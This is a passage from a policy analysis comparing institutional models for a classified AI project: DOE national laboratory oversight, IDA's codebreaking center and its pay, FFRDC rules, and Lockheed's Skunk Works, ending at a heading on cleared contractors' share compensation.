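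The commission proposed that each laboratory and the department agree each year on an operating plan of fewer than ten pages, covering topics including major programs and hiring. The laboratory would be free to act within that plan. The department would pay a fixed fee instead of an incentive fee. NASA had made this change at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory about six years earlier, and staff there said it had cut paperwork. They still had reason to perform well, because good work brought more research money from NASA.

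Augustine sat on both the 2014 panel and the 2015 commission, so the two bodies are less independent than they look. At the time, his former company ran Sandia, and two other commission members, Charles Elachi of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Wanda Austin of the Aerospace Corporation, led FFRDCs. People with such careers know the burdens of oversight well and may underrate its benefits. But the counts of budget categories and inspections do not depend on their opinions, and the members also reported the laboratories' secrecy.

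The commission still preferred contractors to civil servants for running the laboratories. It judged that the 16 contractor-run laboratories recruited better and produced good research more consistently than the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory. The comparison is rough, because about 90 percent of the government-run laboratory's funding went to outside work or program management. Still, it suggests that a contractor may offer advantages even after losing much of its autonomy.

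Ambrose (2016) reports in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* that the department largely agreed with the commission. In a letter to the Energy Secretary that November, Glauthier (2016) wrote that he was pleased with the progress. Yet the commission had found that some 50 earlier reports made much the same recommendations and that none had brought comprehensive change.

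### The case for keeping control

In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, disputed the commission's view that the laboratories suffered mainly from too much supervision. The group accepted that red tape may hurt productivity at some laboratories but argued that the record of others calls for robust oversight.

Los Alamos makes that argument hard to dismiss. It had security and safety failures under the university alone and more safety failures under the consortium, so changing the operator was evidently not enough. Its mistakes could also cost far more than any penalty the department could impose. The 2004 shutdown cost nearly six times the total fee available to the laboratory in 2015. The government has good reason to try to prevent damage that the operator cannot pay for.

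An opening statement at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing (2016) credited the contractor model with bringing in the best experts from industry and universities, but warned that it made accountability difficult. The Energy Department has to answer to Congress for accidents, and it cannot easily defend itself by explaining that it left the details to a contractor.

In 2009 GAO narrowed its high-risk listing for the Energy Department to major contracts and projects at NNSA and the environmental cleanup office. In February 2025 it noted some progress but still wanted better workforce planning and closer monitoring of construction costs and delays.

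The laboratories had many supervisors, but the department still fell behind on basic oversight. Purchasing rules require it to review at least every five years whether it still needs each FFRDC. When GAO checked in 2014, the last such reviews dated from 2005 for Los Alamos and 2007 for Livermore. Livermore's review was two years overdue, even though inspectors were visiting the laboratory several times a day.

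The clearest changes of 2025 and 2026 concerned what the laboratories work on. The department dropped "renewable energy" from the name of one laboratory, which appears in Gallo's list for February 2026 as the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It also gave the laboratories a central part in the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in science. Both decisions were the government's to make under the original bargain, and neither changed the contractors' freedom over methods, pay and hiring.

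### Why the rules accumulate

The commission attributed much of the loss of autonomy to the department's habit of writing stricter requirements for all contractors when a few managed badly. Laboratories with good records therefore faced tighter rules because of failures elsewhere and had less reason to earn the department's trust. The commission wanted the department to penalize only the laboratory at fault, for example by setting closer milestones until its performance improved.

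Officials have understandable reasons to prefer a general rule. After a scandal, it gives the Secretary something to show Congress. An official who removes a rule gets little credit for the hours saved, but could lose their career if the rule might have prevented the next accident. Reforms also lapse more easily than rules. In one earlier administration, the Deputy Secretary screened every data request before it went to the laboratories. By 2015 only the Office of Science still had such a filter, and the other laboratories were again getting requests that nobody had checked for duplication.

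The habit can be broken at individual laboratories. Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven had much better relations with their supervisors in 2015 than a decade earlier. Both belong to the Office of Science, whose leaders see themselves as responsible for the long-term health of their laboratories.

The commission recommended replacing the department's special rules with ordinary federal, state and national standards, but only for unclassified work that involved neither nuclear material nor other high hazards. A classified AI project would not qualify. If the government put the project at Los Alamos or Livermore, its managers would also have to follow the rules adopted after the missing hard drives and the laser accident, and another failure at any weapons laboratory could lead to more.

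## Nonprofit research centers: the Institute for Defense Analyses and its peers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, gives some of its hardest mathematical problems to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that runs three FFRDCs. The NSA sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing, which has offices in Princeton, New Jersey; La Jolla, California; and Bowie, Maryland. IDA describes the center's subject as cryptology, which covers both breaking foreign codes and securing American ones. A frontier AI team would resemble this center more than a weapons laboratory, since the team and the center both depend mainly on researchers, computers and secure rooms.

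### Why the codebreakers work outside the agency

In the late 1950s the NSA was making little progress against the best Soviet ciphers. A panel under William Baker, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, advised President Eisenhower to give some of the research to an outside institute. The NSA had recently moved to Fort Meade, an Army base in Maryland, and its staff were civil servants. IDA opened its codebreaking office in Princeton, close to the university and the Institute for Advanced Study. It could offer mathematicians something like academic life there, and it was not bound by the civil-service pay scale. GAO's *Defense Research Centers* gives 1958 as the center's founding year.

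The center is less independent financially. Its sponsor provided all $333 million of its funding from fiscal year 2008 through 2012, according to GAO's 2014 survey. GAO also examined how agencies reviewed their FFRDCs before renewing them, but it left this center out because its review contained classified material. Outsiders therefore know less about the center's performance than about that of Los Alamos.

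### Hiring for work that applicants cannot see

The center mostly hires mathematicians with doctorates, who must be American citizens and get a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Because it cannot tell applicants much about the problems they would work on, it relies heavily on personal contacts to recruit. It helps that the center's leaders come from the same profession. Ryan Garibaldi, who runs the La Jolla office, and Wayne Raskind, who runs the Princeton office, were both mathematics professors.

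In the 1960s the Princeton office let its staff spend up to half their time on their own mathematics. James Simons, a geometer who had taught at MIT and Harvard, joined in 1964. There he wrote a paper, unrelated to ciphers, that established his reputation among geometers. It was about minimal surfaces, the shapes that soap films take.

Academics can also come for a single summer through programs that mathematicians call SCAMP, in which visiting professors work on a few classified problems with the permanent staff and NSA mathematicians. American universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, so the visitors can earn extra money without giving up their jobs. The center gets new ideas and a chance to assess possible hires. Visitors also need clearances, and a year of vetting for ten weeks of work only makes sense if they come back.

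A classified AI project could copy this for university researchers. It would work less well for staff at frontier developers, who do not have summers free and whose employers would not want them to share unpublished methods with a government center.

### What secrecy costs a researcher

The center's mathematicians can publish unclassified work after a review. In the 1960s, Leonard Baum and Lloyd Welch of the Princeton office developed a way to infer the hidden process behind a sequence of observations. Baum and his colleagues published the mathematics, which later became a standard tool in speech recognition, but they could not publish how the center used it.

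Researchers can lose credit for a discovery that is kept secret. In 1974 an IBM team designing a cipher for the government found a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack for twenty years. He later joined IDA.

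Mathematicians can limit this damage by keeping a separate subject for publication, as Simons did with geometry. AI researchers would find that harder, because someone who trains language models in secret and wants to publish about training them would have to submit nearly every paper to a censor, who would often have reason to refuse. A few years without papers would also make it hard to return to a university, though the gap would matter less at the frontier developers, which now publish little about their best methods.

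### The dismissal of James Simons

IDA's president in 1967 was Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff and served as ambassador to South Vietnam. That October he defended the war in the *New York Times Magazine*. The newspaper published a letter from Simons saying that not everyone at IDA agreed with Taylor, and IDA took no action in response.

Some months later a reporter asked Simons how he could oppose the war and work for the Defense Department. By his own later account, he replied that he would work only on his own mathematics until the war ended, and then only on defense for an equal time. He told his manager about the interview, and the manager telephoned Taylor, who ordered him to fire Simons. Simons protested that he was a permanent member of the staff. He recalled the manager replying that only temporary members had contracts.

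IDA had a reasonable case for dismissing Simons, because he had said publicly that he would stop doing the work it paid him for. But it had tolerated his private mathematics before, and it acted only when he connected that mathematics to the war. No public evidence shows that the NSA or the Pentagon asked for the dismissal. Taylor had reason enough to act without being asked, because the government funded nearly all of IDA's work and an embarrassing interview could have damaged that relationship.

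He was more sensitive because students at Princeton and Columbia were protesting against their universities' ties to IDA, which a group of universities had helped govern since its early years. The universities gave up their formal role in 1968. IDA's staff had academic offices and colleagues and a good deal of academic freedom in their mathematics, but no tenure. An AI researcher who moves to such a center for its independence should expect the same limits on public dissent.

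Stony Brook University hired Simons to chair its mathematics department in 1968. He later founded Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund that made him a multibillionaire, and recruited Baum and other former IDA codebreakers to it. Mathematicians who can find faint patterns in noisy data are valuable on Wall Street, where, unlike at IDA, they can own part of what they build.

### What the centers pay

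GAO's survey is the best public comparison, although it is old. GAO divided each center's total staff spending, including benefits, by its number of full-time employees. The spending column comes from Gallo and is more recent.

| | IDA's Center for Communications and Computing | Aerospace Corporation's center | Lincoln Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | IDA, a nonprofit | The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
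| Main work | Codes and ciphers | Engineering advice on satellites and rockets | Radar, communications and other defense electronics |
| Federally funded research spending, fiscal year 2024 | $85.2 million | $1.31 billion | $1.36 billion |
| Average full-time staff, fiscal years 2010–12 | 283 | 3,717 | 3,214 |
| Average cost per employee, fiscal years 2010–12 | $143,633 | $177,848 | $120,418 |

Aerospace had the highest average of the 30 centers in the survey. The averages include support staff, so a center with many technicians has a lower average than one with mostly senior engineers. If IDA's figure has grown in line with American wages, it is now a little over $200,000, or about a sixth of what Anthropic spends per employee.

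The centers paid far less than the compensation cap allowed, so the cap does not explain the gap. The cap rose from $693,951 in 2010 to $952,308 in 2012 because officials at the time calculated it from executive pay at large public companies.

ProPublica's *Institute For Defense Analyses* has more recent pay figures for IDA's best-paid people, taken from its tax filings. In the year to September 2024, the directors of the three codebreaking offices each received between $352,000 and $369,000, plus $44,000 to $81,000 in other compensation such as retirement contributions. Garibaldi's pay had risen by 32 percent since 2021, but an average Anthropic employee still costs almost three times as much as he does.

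The filings rarely name ordinary researchers, but they do list Coppersmith, who received $258,935 in the year to September 2017, plus $46,723 in other compensation. That is well above the civil-service limit and more than most professors earn, but about half the salary a leading AI researcher now gets before any shares.

IDA can pay one person more than the government will reimburse. Its 2024 filing lists $834,467 in pay for its chief executive, Norton Schwartz. The reimbursement cap for that year was $646,000, so IDA probably covered part of his pay from its own money. It could not do this for many people. The codebreaking center's entire research spending in fiscal year 2024 would pay for 28 researchers at $3 million each.

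### Substitutes for shares

A nonprofit may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it, so anything it can offer in place of shares is worth much less than a stake in a growing company.

Retirement benefits are the most ordinary substitute for shares. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Form 5500* (2025) shows that IDA has a tax-qualified retirement plan, and employer contributions to such plans make up part of the "other compensation" in its tax filings. A center can also pay bonuses or promise a large sum to people who stay for five years. Such a promise would work like vesting shares, except that the award could not become worth ten times as much and the center would have to find the cash to pay it.

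For tax years that begin in 2026 or later, tax-exempt employers also owe a 21 percent tax on almost any employee's pay above $1 million. A nonprofit that matched the $3 million pay of the researcher in the earlier example would owe $420,000 a year on top of her pay.

A center could in principle use its fee to supplement salaries. DFARS's *Fee requirements for FFRDCs*, part of the Defense Department's supplement to the purchasing rules, directs officials to consider a nonprofit center's existing reserves, building plans, need for working capital and "ordinary and necessary" unreimbursed costs. An official might accept a modest salary supplement as one of these costs, but millions of dollars per researcher would be difficult to justify as ordinary.

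IDA has little money left over after expenses. In the year to September 2024 it had a surplus of $16.4 million, but its investments and asset sales brought in $16.6 million, so its contracts roughly broke even. The entire surplus would cover the unreimbursed pay of seven such researchers. The year before, IDA lost $17.3 million.

The remaining substitutes are nonfinancial and include interesting problems that exist nowhere else, excellent colleagues, a stable job and, at least in Simons's day, time for one's own research. IDA's *Who We Are* likewise offers recruits professional growth and work with a greater purpose. These attractions have kept a small codebreaking center going since the 1950s and might also draw some AI researchers who have already made their money. But if a project needed hundreds of mid-career people, most of them would have to give up a fortune to join.

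Some people at the other centers have left to make more money in business. In 1957 two Lincoln Laboratory engineers, Ken Olsen and Harlan Anderson, left to found Digital Equipment Corporation. They had learned to build computers at the laboratory, which could not give them a share in computer sales. Digital became one of the largest computer makers in the world.

### Why Aerospace is a nonprofit

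The Aerospace Corporation exists because a company tried to be both adviser and supplier. In the 1950s the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge directed the technical side of the Air Force's missile program, which gave it access to other contractors' designs and a say in what the Air Force bought. The Air Force barred the firm from making hardware for the missiles, but its merger with a manufacturer in 1958 made competitors doubt that this separation would last. After criticism in Congress, the Air Force moved much of the advisory work to a new nonprofit, Aerospace, in 1960. The merged company, later called TRW, could then compete for hardware contracts.

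Lincoln Laboratory began in 1951, when the Air Force asked MIT to design a defense against Soviet bombers. MIT kept the laboratory but didn't want to run the finished air-defense system, and the new nonprofit MITRE took over much of that work in 1958. In both cases the government paid for a separate organization so that its technical advisers would have no product to sell. A frontier AI developer that advised the Pentagon on which models to trust while selling it one of them would have the same conflict of interest as Ramo-Wooldridge.

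### Access in return for independence

Under the current rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), an FFRDC may see even other companies' proprietary data in return for staying independent and free of conflicts of interest.

*DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), a Defense Department instruction, also requires individual employees to be free of conflicts. Under DFARS's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the department may not fund a center if one of its trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's policy on such conflicts. An AI executive could join the board of a center like IDA's only under such a policy.

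Before renewing a center's agreement for up to five more years, the sponsor must consider whether another organization could do the work and whether the managers run the center economically. The agency head must approve the result. These reviews rarely threaten jobs, and GAO found that the three largest sponsors had recommended keeping every center they reviewed. The long relationship with the sponsor is part of what attracts staff.

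Companies that compete for the same work dislike the arrangement. According to Gallo, the Professional Services Council, which represents them, argues that many private engineering firms are now free of conflicts and as capable as the nonprofits. The Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory panel of business leaders, agreed in 2016 that companies could supply most of the technical services. It still saw good reasons to use FFRDCs where the work involved conflicts of interest or access to competitors' confidential information.

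This dispute matters for AI because a sponsor that wants a new center must first verify that existing sources cannot meet its needs effectively. The best AI researchers and models are at private companies, so the sponsor would have to argue that those companies cannot do the work in the required secrecy, or that the government needs someone who is not selling a model. The second argument is stronger for a center that tests AI systems than for one that builds them.

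### Limits on staff and on new centers

Congress limits how much work the Defense Department can give its centers by setting a yearly ceiling on staff years of technical effort, each equal to 1,810 paid hours. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* puts the ceiling at 6,053 staff years, including 1,148 for centers that produce studies and analysis. The department divides the total among its centers, whose sponsors ask for far more than it can allocate. Defense officials told GAO that some work has to wait for later years as a result.

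An AI center with 2,000 technical staff would use a third of the ceiling, so other centers would have to shrink unless Congress raised it. Staff years paid from the intelligence budgets are counted separately, so an AI project under the NSA might not count toward the main ceiling, though Congress can limit those staff years too.

Two different laws restrict new Defense centers, and it is easy to confuse them.

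| | Notice-to-Congress rule | Appropriations ban |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Permanent, until Congress repeals it | One year at a time; Congress has renewed it every year since 1993 |
| What it requires | A report on the center's purpose, mission and scope, then a 60-day wait | No new Defense Department FFRDC at all |
| How a sponsor can satisfy it | Send the report and wait | It cannot; Congress must drop the ban or make an exception |

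The notice rule is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Limitation on the creation of new FFRDC's*. It applies to Defense Department money spent on any center that did not exist before June 2, 1986, even when Homeland Security or NASA spends it. The appropriations ban prevents the Pentagon from opening an AI center, though the notice rule alone would seem to allow one about two months after the Pentagon writes to Congress. The ban would also cover the proposed National AI Laboratory if the Pentagon sponsored it.

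The Pentagon could also give AI work to an existing center. Lincoln Laboratory would be a plausible choice, since it does secret research on electronics and computing. The work would have to fit the center's current purpose, because changing that purpose requires many of the same steps as creating a new center. The center would also have to do the work without exceeding the staff ceiling.

### Could a center sell its own AI model?

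A center could more easily maintain private-sector pay if it had commercial customers, but the rules make that nearly impossible for an FFRDC. It may not use its privileged access to information or facilities to compete with the private sector. Selling a chatbot to a bank would break this rule if the center had trained the model on government computers or with the help of government data, even though the separate ban on competing for federal contracts would not prevent the sale.

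The sponsor would have other grounds to object. All of the center's work must fit its purpose, and the sponsoring agreement determines whether it can accept outside customers. The regulation's examples of such customers are other federal agencies, state and local governments, and nonprofits. A center with its own model on the market would also have a financial interest in every judgment about AI that it gave the government.

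DFARS's *Sponsoring agreements* makes an exception for the Defense Department's research laboratories, naming Lincoln, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a laboratory run by IDA. They may compete for research money by responding to solicitations, but only for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or the transfer of technology.

An AI developer could reply that it would be the center's parent organization, to which the ban on competing does not apply. Leidos, a publicly traded company, sells services to the government while its subsidiary runs a national cancer research laboratory. Anthropic or OpenAI could likewise set up a separate unit to run a classified AI center and keep selling its own models. The developer could also pay the center's staff in its own shares, as long as it covered the costs that the government refused to reimburse.

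The reply is correct about the parent's existing business, but it does not solve the problem of the center. Leidos sells no product whose value depends on what its cancer laboratory discovers, whereas nearly any improvement in training would help an AI developer's commercial models. Yet the center could not pass on classified methods or what it learned from its special access.

The shares would also create a conflict of interest. A researcher at the center who received $2.5 million a year in Anthropic stock would have a strong personal interest in any finding that favored Anthropic's models over OpenAI's. The sponsor could reduce the conflict by barring the center from giving purchasing advice or seeing competitors' data, but would give up much of what distinguishes an FFRDC from an ordinary contractor. The developer would also have to separate its researchers doing classified work from its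 commercial researchers, and neither group would benefit from the other's best ideas.

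## Lockheed's Skunk Works: a secret division of a commercial company

For decades Lockheed, which had shareholders and sold airliners, ran a secret engineering division in Burbank, California, known as the Skunk Works. Its engineers designed spy planes and a stealth fighter while staying on Lockheed's payroll. A frontier AI developer that set up a classified team among its own staff would be trying something similar.

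Lockheed traces the division to 1943, when the engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson and a small team designed and built the XP-80 jet fighter in 143 days, a week less than the contract allowed. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works Legacy*, the team started work on a handshake agreement, and the formal contract arrived four months later.

### How the CIA bought the U-2

The U-2 was a light, fragile aircraft that photographed the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet, where Soviet fighters could not reach it. President Eisenhower approved it in November 1954 on condition that it stay clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy, according to an internal history by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA, 1992). He put the CIA in charge, with help from the Air Force. Censors removed the prices from early public versions of this history. *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson,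 2013) describes a fuller version in which the agency restored most of them.

Lockheed had promoted the design, but its executives hesitated because the company was already busy. They sent Johnson to Washington with orders not to commit to anything. Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official, told him that the government was in effect drafting him and that he might have to take leave from Lockheed. Johnson used this to persuade his superiors, who agreed the evening he returned.

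Within about two weeks Johnson had taken 25 engineers off other Lockheed projects without being able to tell their supervisors why. The staff grew to 81, and their working week went from 45 hours to 65. Johnson put the engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line so mechanics could bring a problem straight to the drafting tables. The engineers could usually correct the design within hours, and penciled the changes onto the drawings.

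The CIA told Lockheed what the plane had to do but left out the Air Force's usual detailed technical specifications, and Johnson agreed that omitting them would save a lot of money. Lockheed asked for $26 million for 20 airframes, a two-seat trainer and spare parts, with the Air Force supplying the engines. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, could offer only $22.5 million because he needed the rest of a $35 million budget for cameras and life-support equipment. The two sides agreed on a fixed-price contract at his figure, to be reviewed three-quarters of the way through if costs seemed likely to exceed it.

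They never needed the review. Johnson had the first aircraft ready on July 25, 1955, less than eight months after the go-ahead. In 1958 Lockheed and the government settled on a final price of $18,977,597 for the 20 planes, or about $949,000 each, including a profit of $1,952,055, or 11.5 percent of costs, according to the CIA history. Lockheed would have kept the $3.5 million difference from the original figure under an ordinary fixed-price contract, but under this one the government paid less because the planes had cost less.

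The U-2 was also cheap because Lockheed built much of it with tooling from its F-104 fighter. The CIA's historians write that only the wings and tail were unique. Chris Pocock, who has written several books on the aircraft, questions this in comments that Richelson published, noting that a change of engine had also altered the shape of the rear fuselage.

### Secret money and cover stories

A 1949 law lets the CIA's director spend money without the vouchers that other agencies need. The agency could therefore skip competitive bidding, which would have revealed the project to other companies, and Lockheed could buy most supplies without public tenders. On February 21, 1955, nine days before the formal contract, Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, wrote a check for $1,256,000 and mailed it to Johnson's home.

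When Johnson ordered altimeters that could read up to 80,000 feet, the manufacturer was puzzled because its instruments stopped at 45,000. CIA security officers briefed a few of its executives and invented a story about experimental rocket planes. By contrast, the agency told James Baker, who designed the camera lenses, to work openly and not classify his papers. He was already designing other lenses, and special precautions would have drawn attention to these. In messages, the agency called the aircraft "articles" and the pilots "drivers."

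Finding a place to fly the plane was harder. Johnson, Bissell and two colleagues chose a dry lake in Nevada next to the nuclear test site, and Eisenhower approved adding the land, known as Area 51, to that site. Johnson named the base Paradise Ranch to make it sound more attractive to his workers.

An AI developer could keep the purpose of a classified model secret in similar ways, but it would struggle to hide the computers. A large training cluster needs a huge building and as much electricity as a city, and thousands of suppliers and utility workers would know about it. The developer's best cover would be its commercial business, because buying more chips would not look unusual.

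### Kelly Johnson's 14 rules

Johnson turned his methods into 14 rules for running a secret project. They apply to both the company and its government customer, and many would not work if only the company followed them.

| Purpose | What Johnson wanted | In a secret AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One manager with nearly complete control, who reports to a division president or higher (rule 1) | Possible if the manager has computers that product teams cannot claim |
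| Small numbers | Small project offices in the company and the government, and very few staff (rules 2 and 3) | Easier for adapting a model than for training one |
| Little paperwork | Simple drawings, few reports, and a monthly forecast of total costs (rules 4 to 6) | Close to how many software teams already work |
| Delegation | The company chooses suppliers, avoids duplicate inspections and tests its own aircraft (rules 7 to 9) | The government might want its own tests of a dangerous model |
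| Clear terms | Early agreement on specifications, including military standards the company will not follow, and prompt funding (rules 10 and 11) | Funding is easy to promise, but a new model's abilities are hard to specify |
| Trust and secrecy | Daily contact with the customer and strict control of outsiders' access (rules 12 and 13) | Harder if the team needs help from many uncleared colleagues |
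| Reward | Higher pay for good work, regardless of how many people someone supervises (rule 14) | Already common at AI developers |

Rule 1 gives the manager "practically complete control of his program in all aspects," in the version printed in Noise Between Stations' *Kelly Johnson's Rules for Skunk Works*. This control protected him from Lockheed's other departments and from officials. Johnson could pull engineers off other projects because Lockheed's top executives had approved it. A manager with less influence could not have used the rule the same way.

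Limiting the staff made the work both faster and more secure. Johnson needed fewer meetings and written instructions, and fewer outsiders could learn about the plane. The CIA also planned a U-2 headquarters of only 25 people, 18 of its own and seven from the Air Force. Pocock remarks that the figure today would be 125. The Energy Department's site offices took nearly the opposite approach.

Prompt funding kept the company from borrowing to finance the government's project. Mutual trust, in the wording Michigan Tech reproduces, meant "very close cooperation" every day, which cut correspondence to a minimum. The customer still did not accept everything. On OXCART, the CIA's faster successor to the U-2, technical trouble delayed the first flight from 1961 to 1962, and the agency stationed its own engineer at Lockheed to monitor the work.

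### What the engineers earned

The engineers worked for Lockheed salaries. In large companies, people often have to manage a bigger department to get a raise, which gives a brilliant designer reason to hire people he does not need or to stop designing. With Rule 14, Johnson wanted to pay such a person more for the work itself. AI developers already pay people this way on a far larger scale.

Shares were probably a minor part of the attraction. Lockheed was a public company, so its engineers could buy and sell its stock. But the U-2 earned less than $2 million in profit at a company that sold hundreds of millions of dollars of aircraft a year, and investors could not value a spy plane they did not know about. The profit belonged to the shareholders, but if Lockheed had divided all of it among the 81 staff, each would have received about $24,000, perhaps three or four years' salary for an engineer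 at the time.

This weak link between secret work and the share price could help an AI developer. Its researchers on classified projects could keep stock whose value came from the commercial business, as cleared employees at some newer defense companies do. The stock would give them a reason to stay, though it would not reward them much for the secret project's success.

### The F-117 under special access rules

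The Skunk Works began full-scale development of the F-117 stealth fighter, a special access program, under a contract of November 16, 1978. Its engineers had already flown two smaller prototypes, called Have Blue, to show that an aircraft could be almost invisible to radar.

The prototypes gave Lockheed's engineers a head start, but they still had to hide the hot exhaust and make existing electronics work in an oddly shaped plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) uses declassified data and interviews to correct the impression that the program went smoothly. Lockheed built 59 of the aircraft.

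When the Pentagon revealed the F-117 in November 1988, financial analysts estimated its price at $85 million to $100 million per aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The 59 aircraft would then have cost $5 billion to $6 billion in total. The estimate was unofficial, but a program anywhere near that size could not operate like the U-2 program, with a few dozen engineers and payment by mailed check.

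Three of the fighters had crashed by then, killing two pilots. A group of Burbank workers had also sued Lockheed, claiming that the radar-absorbing materials had endangered their health. The Pentagon denied that the lawsuit had influenced its decision to reveal the plane. Secrecy makes such claims harder to pursue, because workers may not be allowed to tell a doctor or lawyer what they handled.

### The missing documents

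In June 1986 John Dingell, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, wrote to Lockheed that an audit had found hundreds of secret and top-secret documents, films and other items missing at Burbank. The Los Angeles Times (1986) connected the missing items to the "F-19," the name outsiders used for the stealth fighter. A month later Lockheed's chairman, Lawrence Kitchen, admitted an "inexcusable" lapse (Los Angeles Times, *Lockheed Admits Security 'Lapse' on Secret Data*, 1986). In its first count, the company found 1,460 documents missing or improperly recorded.

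Lockheed did not trust that count and started again. GAO's *Information Security* (1987) reports that the new inventory listed 2,395 top-secret and 56,248 secret documents and found 4,343 discrepancies. By July 1987 Lockheed considered all but 586 of them resolved. However, it had counted 1,461 documents as resolved because the people responsible for them believed they had accidentally destroyed them. The Pentagon's security representative at the plant rejected that reasoning, along with 145 miscellaneous explanations, and put the unresolved total at 2,192.

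The causes were mundane. Lockheed had not taken regular inventories, its records contained errors, and employees had destroyed papers without completing the forms. Its documents were also spread over 53 control stations. Lockheed later cut these to 23, hired a new security director, computerized the records and stopped renewing the badges of employees who missed their security briefings. Some of the investigations were also poor. An investigator looking for copy 19 of one document accounted for copy 20 twice, once as destroyed and once as sent to another contractor.

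The Pentagon found no sign that outsiders had obtained the papers, but Donald Hicks, the undersecretary responsible for research, could not rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands*. *Pentagon holds back 'stealth' progress cash* reports that in one known breach, an employee took plans of the fighter home to impress his girlfriend, who told the company.

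Hicks withheld a substantial part of Lockheed's progress payments until it fixed the problem. He also ordered the company not to charge the government for its internal investigation, according to Stars and Stripes (1986). The government could therefore punish Lockheed by withholding money, a penalty it could not use against AT&T at Sandia because AT&T took no fee.

*GAO's Information Security (1986)* called for the Defense Department to inspect special access contracts. The Air Force carried out four formal security inspections at Burbank between June 1986 and June 1987, as well as many informal visits. But GAO could not judge how much damage the missing papers might do, because the Pentagon had told Lockheed to withhold the necessary information about the program.

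The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Northrop also could not find 780 classified documents from its stealth bomber program, out of more than 2.7 million. Northrop's rate of missing documents looks far lower than Lockheed's, but the two companies' totals probably cover different kinds of documents.

The affair also raised a problem specific to public companies. In a letter to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, Dingell discussed the missing documents under the heading of failure to meet disclosure requirements (U.S. House of Representatives, 1987). A listed AI developer such as Anthropic could face the same conflict if a classified project went badly wrong. Shareholders would want to know about a loss that might lose the company its government business, but security rules might forbid executives to explain it.

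### Failures that are easier to forget

Much of the Skunk Works' reputation comes from people who had reason to admire it. Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson as its head, wrote the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Johnson, *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* (1995). Lockheed Martin uses the early successes in its publicity. The CIA's historians had better access to the records, but they were also writing about one of their own agency's successes.

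Less successful projects get less attention. In the late 1950s Johnson's team worked on a hydrogen-fueled spy plane but gave it up after concluding that it could not fly far enough. The U-2 also had a failed component, a camera with a 180-inch focal length that was too sensitive to vibration. The CIA shelved it after a test flight in 1957 and was not very satisfied with a redesigned version five years later.

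Other companies' secret programs could fail more expensively. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop the Navy's A-12 attack plane for at most about $4.8 billion. The aircraft became too heavy and fell behind schedule, while special access rules limited how many people could see the warning signs. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown, and the lawsuit over the money lasted until 2014. Secrecy and a price ceiling had worked well for the U-2, but Lockheed had adapted that plane from an existing fighter, while the A-12 needed much more new technology.

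According to *Managing Lockheed’s Skunk Works*, Johnson complained that although he had explained his methods many times, "very seldom has the formula been followed." He meant this as a criticism of others, but it could also mean that few projects have what his had, including an unusually able manager, a trusting customer and a goal that a small team can reach.

### Would it work for a frontier AI developer?

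Anthropic has about 65 times as many people as the 81 Johnson had on the U-2. Most of them do not train models, but a frontier model depends on large groups who prepare data, write training software, keep the computers running and test the results. Clearing 81 people is manageable even at today's pace, but a developer that had to clear a thousand, many of them foreign citizens, would lose much of what made the Skunk Works fast.

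Lockheed could also separate its secret engineers physically. They designed the U-2 in a secure area at Burbank. A cargo plane carried the first one, with its wings and tail removed, to the desert base, where Lockheed mechanics spent six days preparing it to fly. AI researchers, by contrast, share code, experimental results and computing clusters with colleagues across the company. A secret team would need its own copy of the code and would have to transfer every later commercial improvement into the secret system.

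The U-2 also had no commercial customers, whereas a frontier AI developer earns most of its money by selling businesses and the public access to its models. Withdrawing its main model from sale would lose it the income that supports its researchers' pay and the value of their shares. It could make a separate model for the government, but training one from scratch would take people and computers away from the commercial business.

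The documents Lockheed lost track of were aircraft plans, which are easier to steal than an aircraft. An AI project has the same weakness, because everything valuable in a model can be copied. Computers can record who opens a file more reliably than Lockheed's paper forms did, as long as somebody checks the records.

A developer could follow Lockheed most closely by having a small cleared team adapt an existing commercial model for secret work, much as Johnson built the U-2 with the F-104's tooling. A few dozen people might be enough, and they could keep their pay, shares and managers. The government's data and the adapted model would be kept inside the team's secure area. The original weights and training methods would remain with the commercial staff and be no safer from theft than before.

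## Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX: company shares for cleared staff

Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX all employ people with security clearances and pay many of their staff partly in shares. Palantir sells software that lets armies, spy agencies and businesses combine and search their data. Anduril makes drones, radar and missile engines. SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which trains the Grok models, so it is now both a cleared contractor and a frontier AI developer.

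### How staff receive shares

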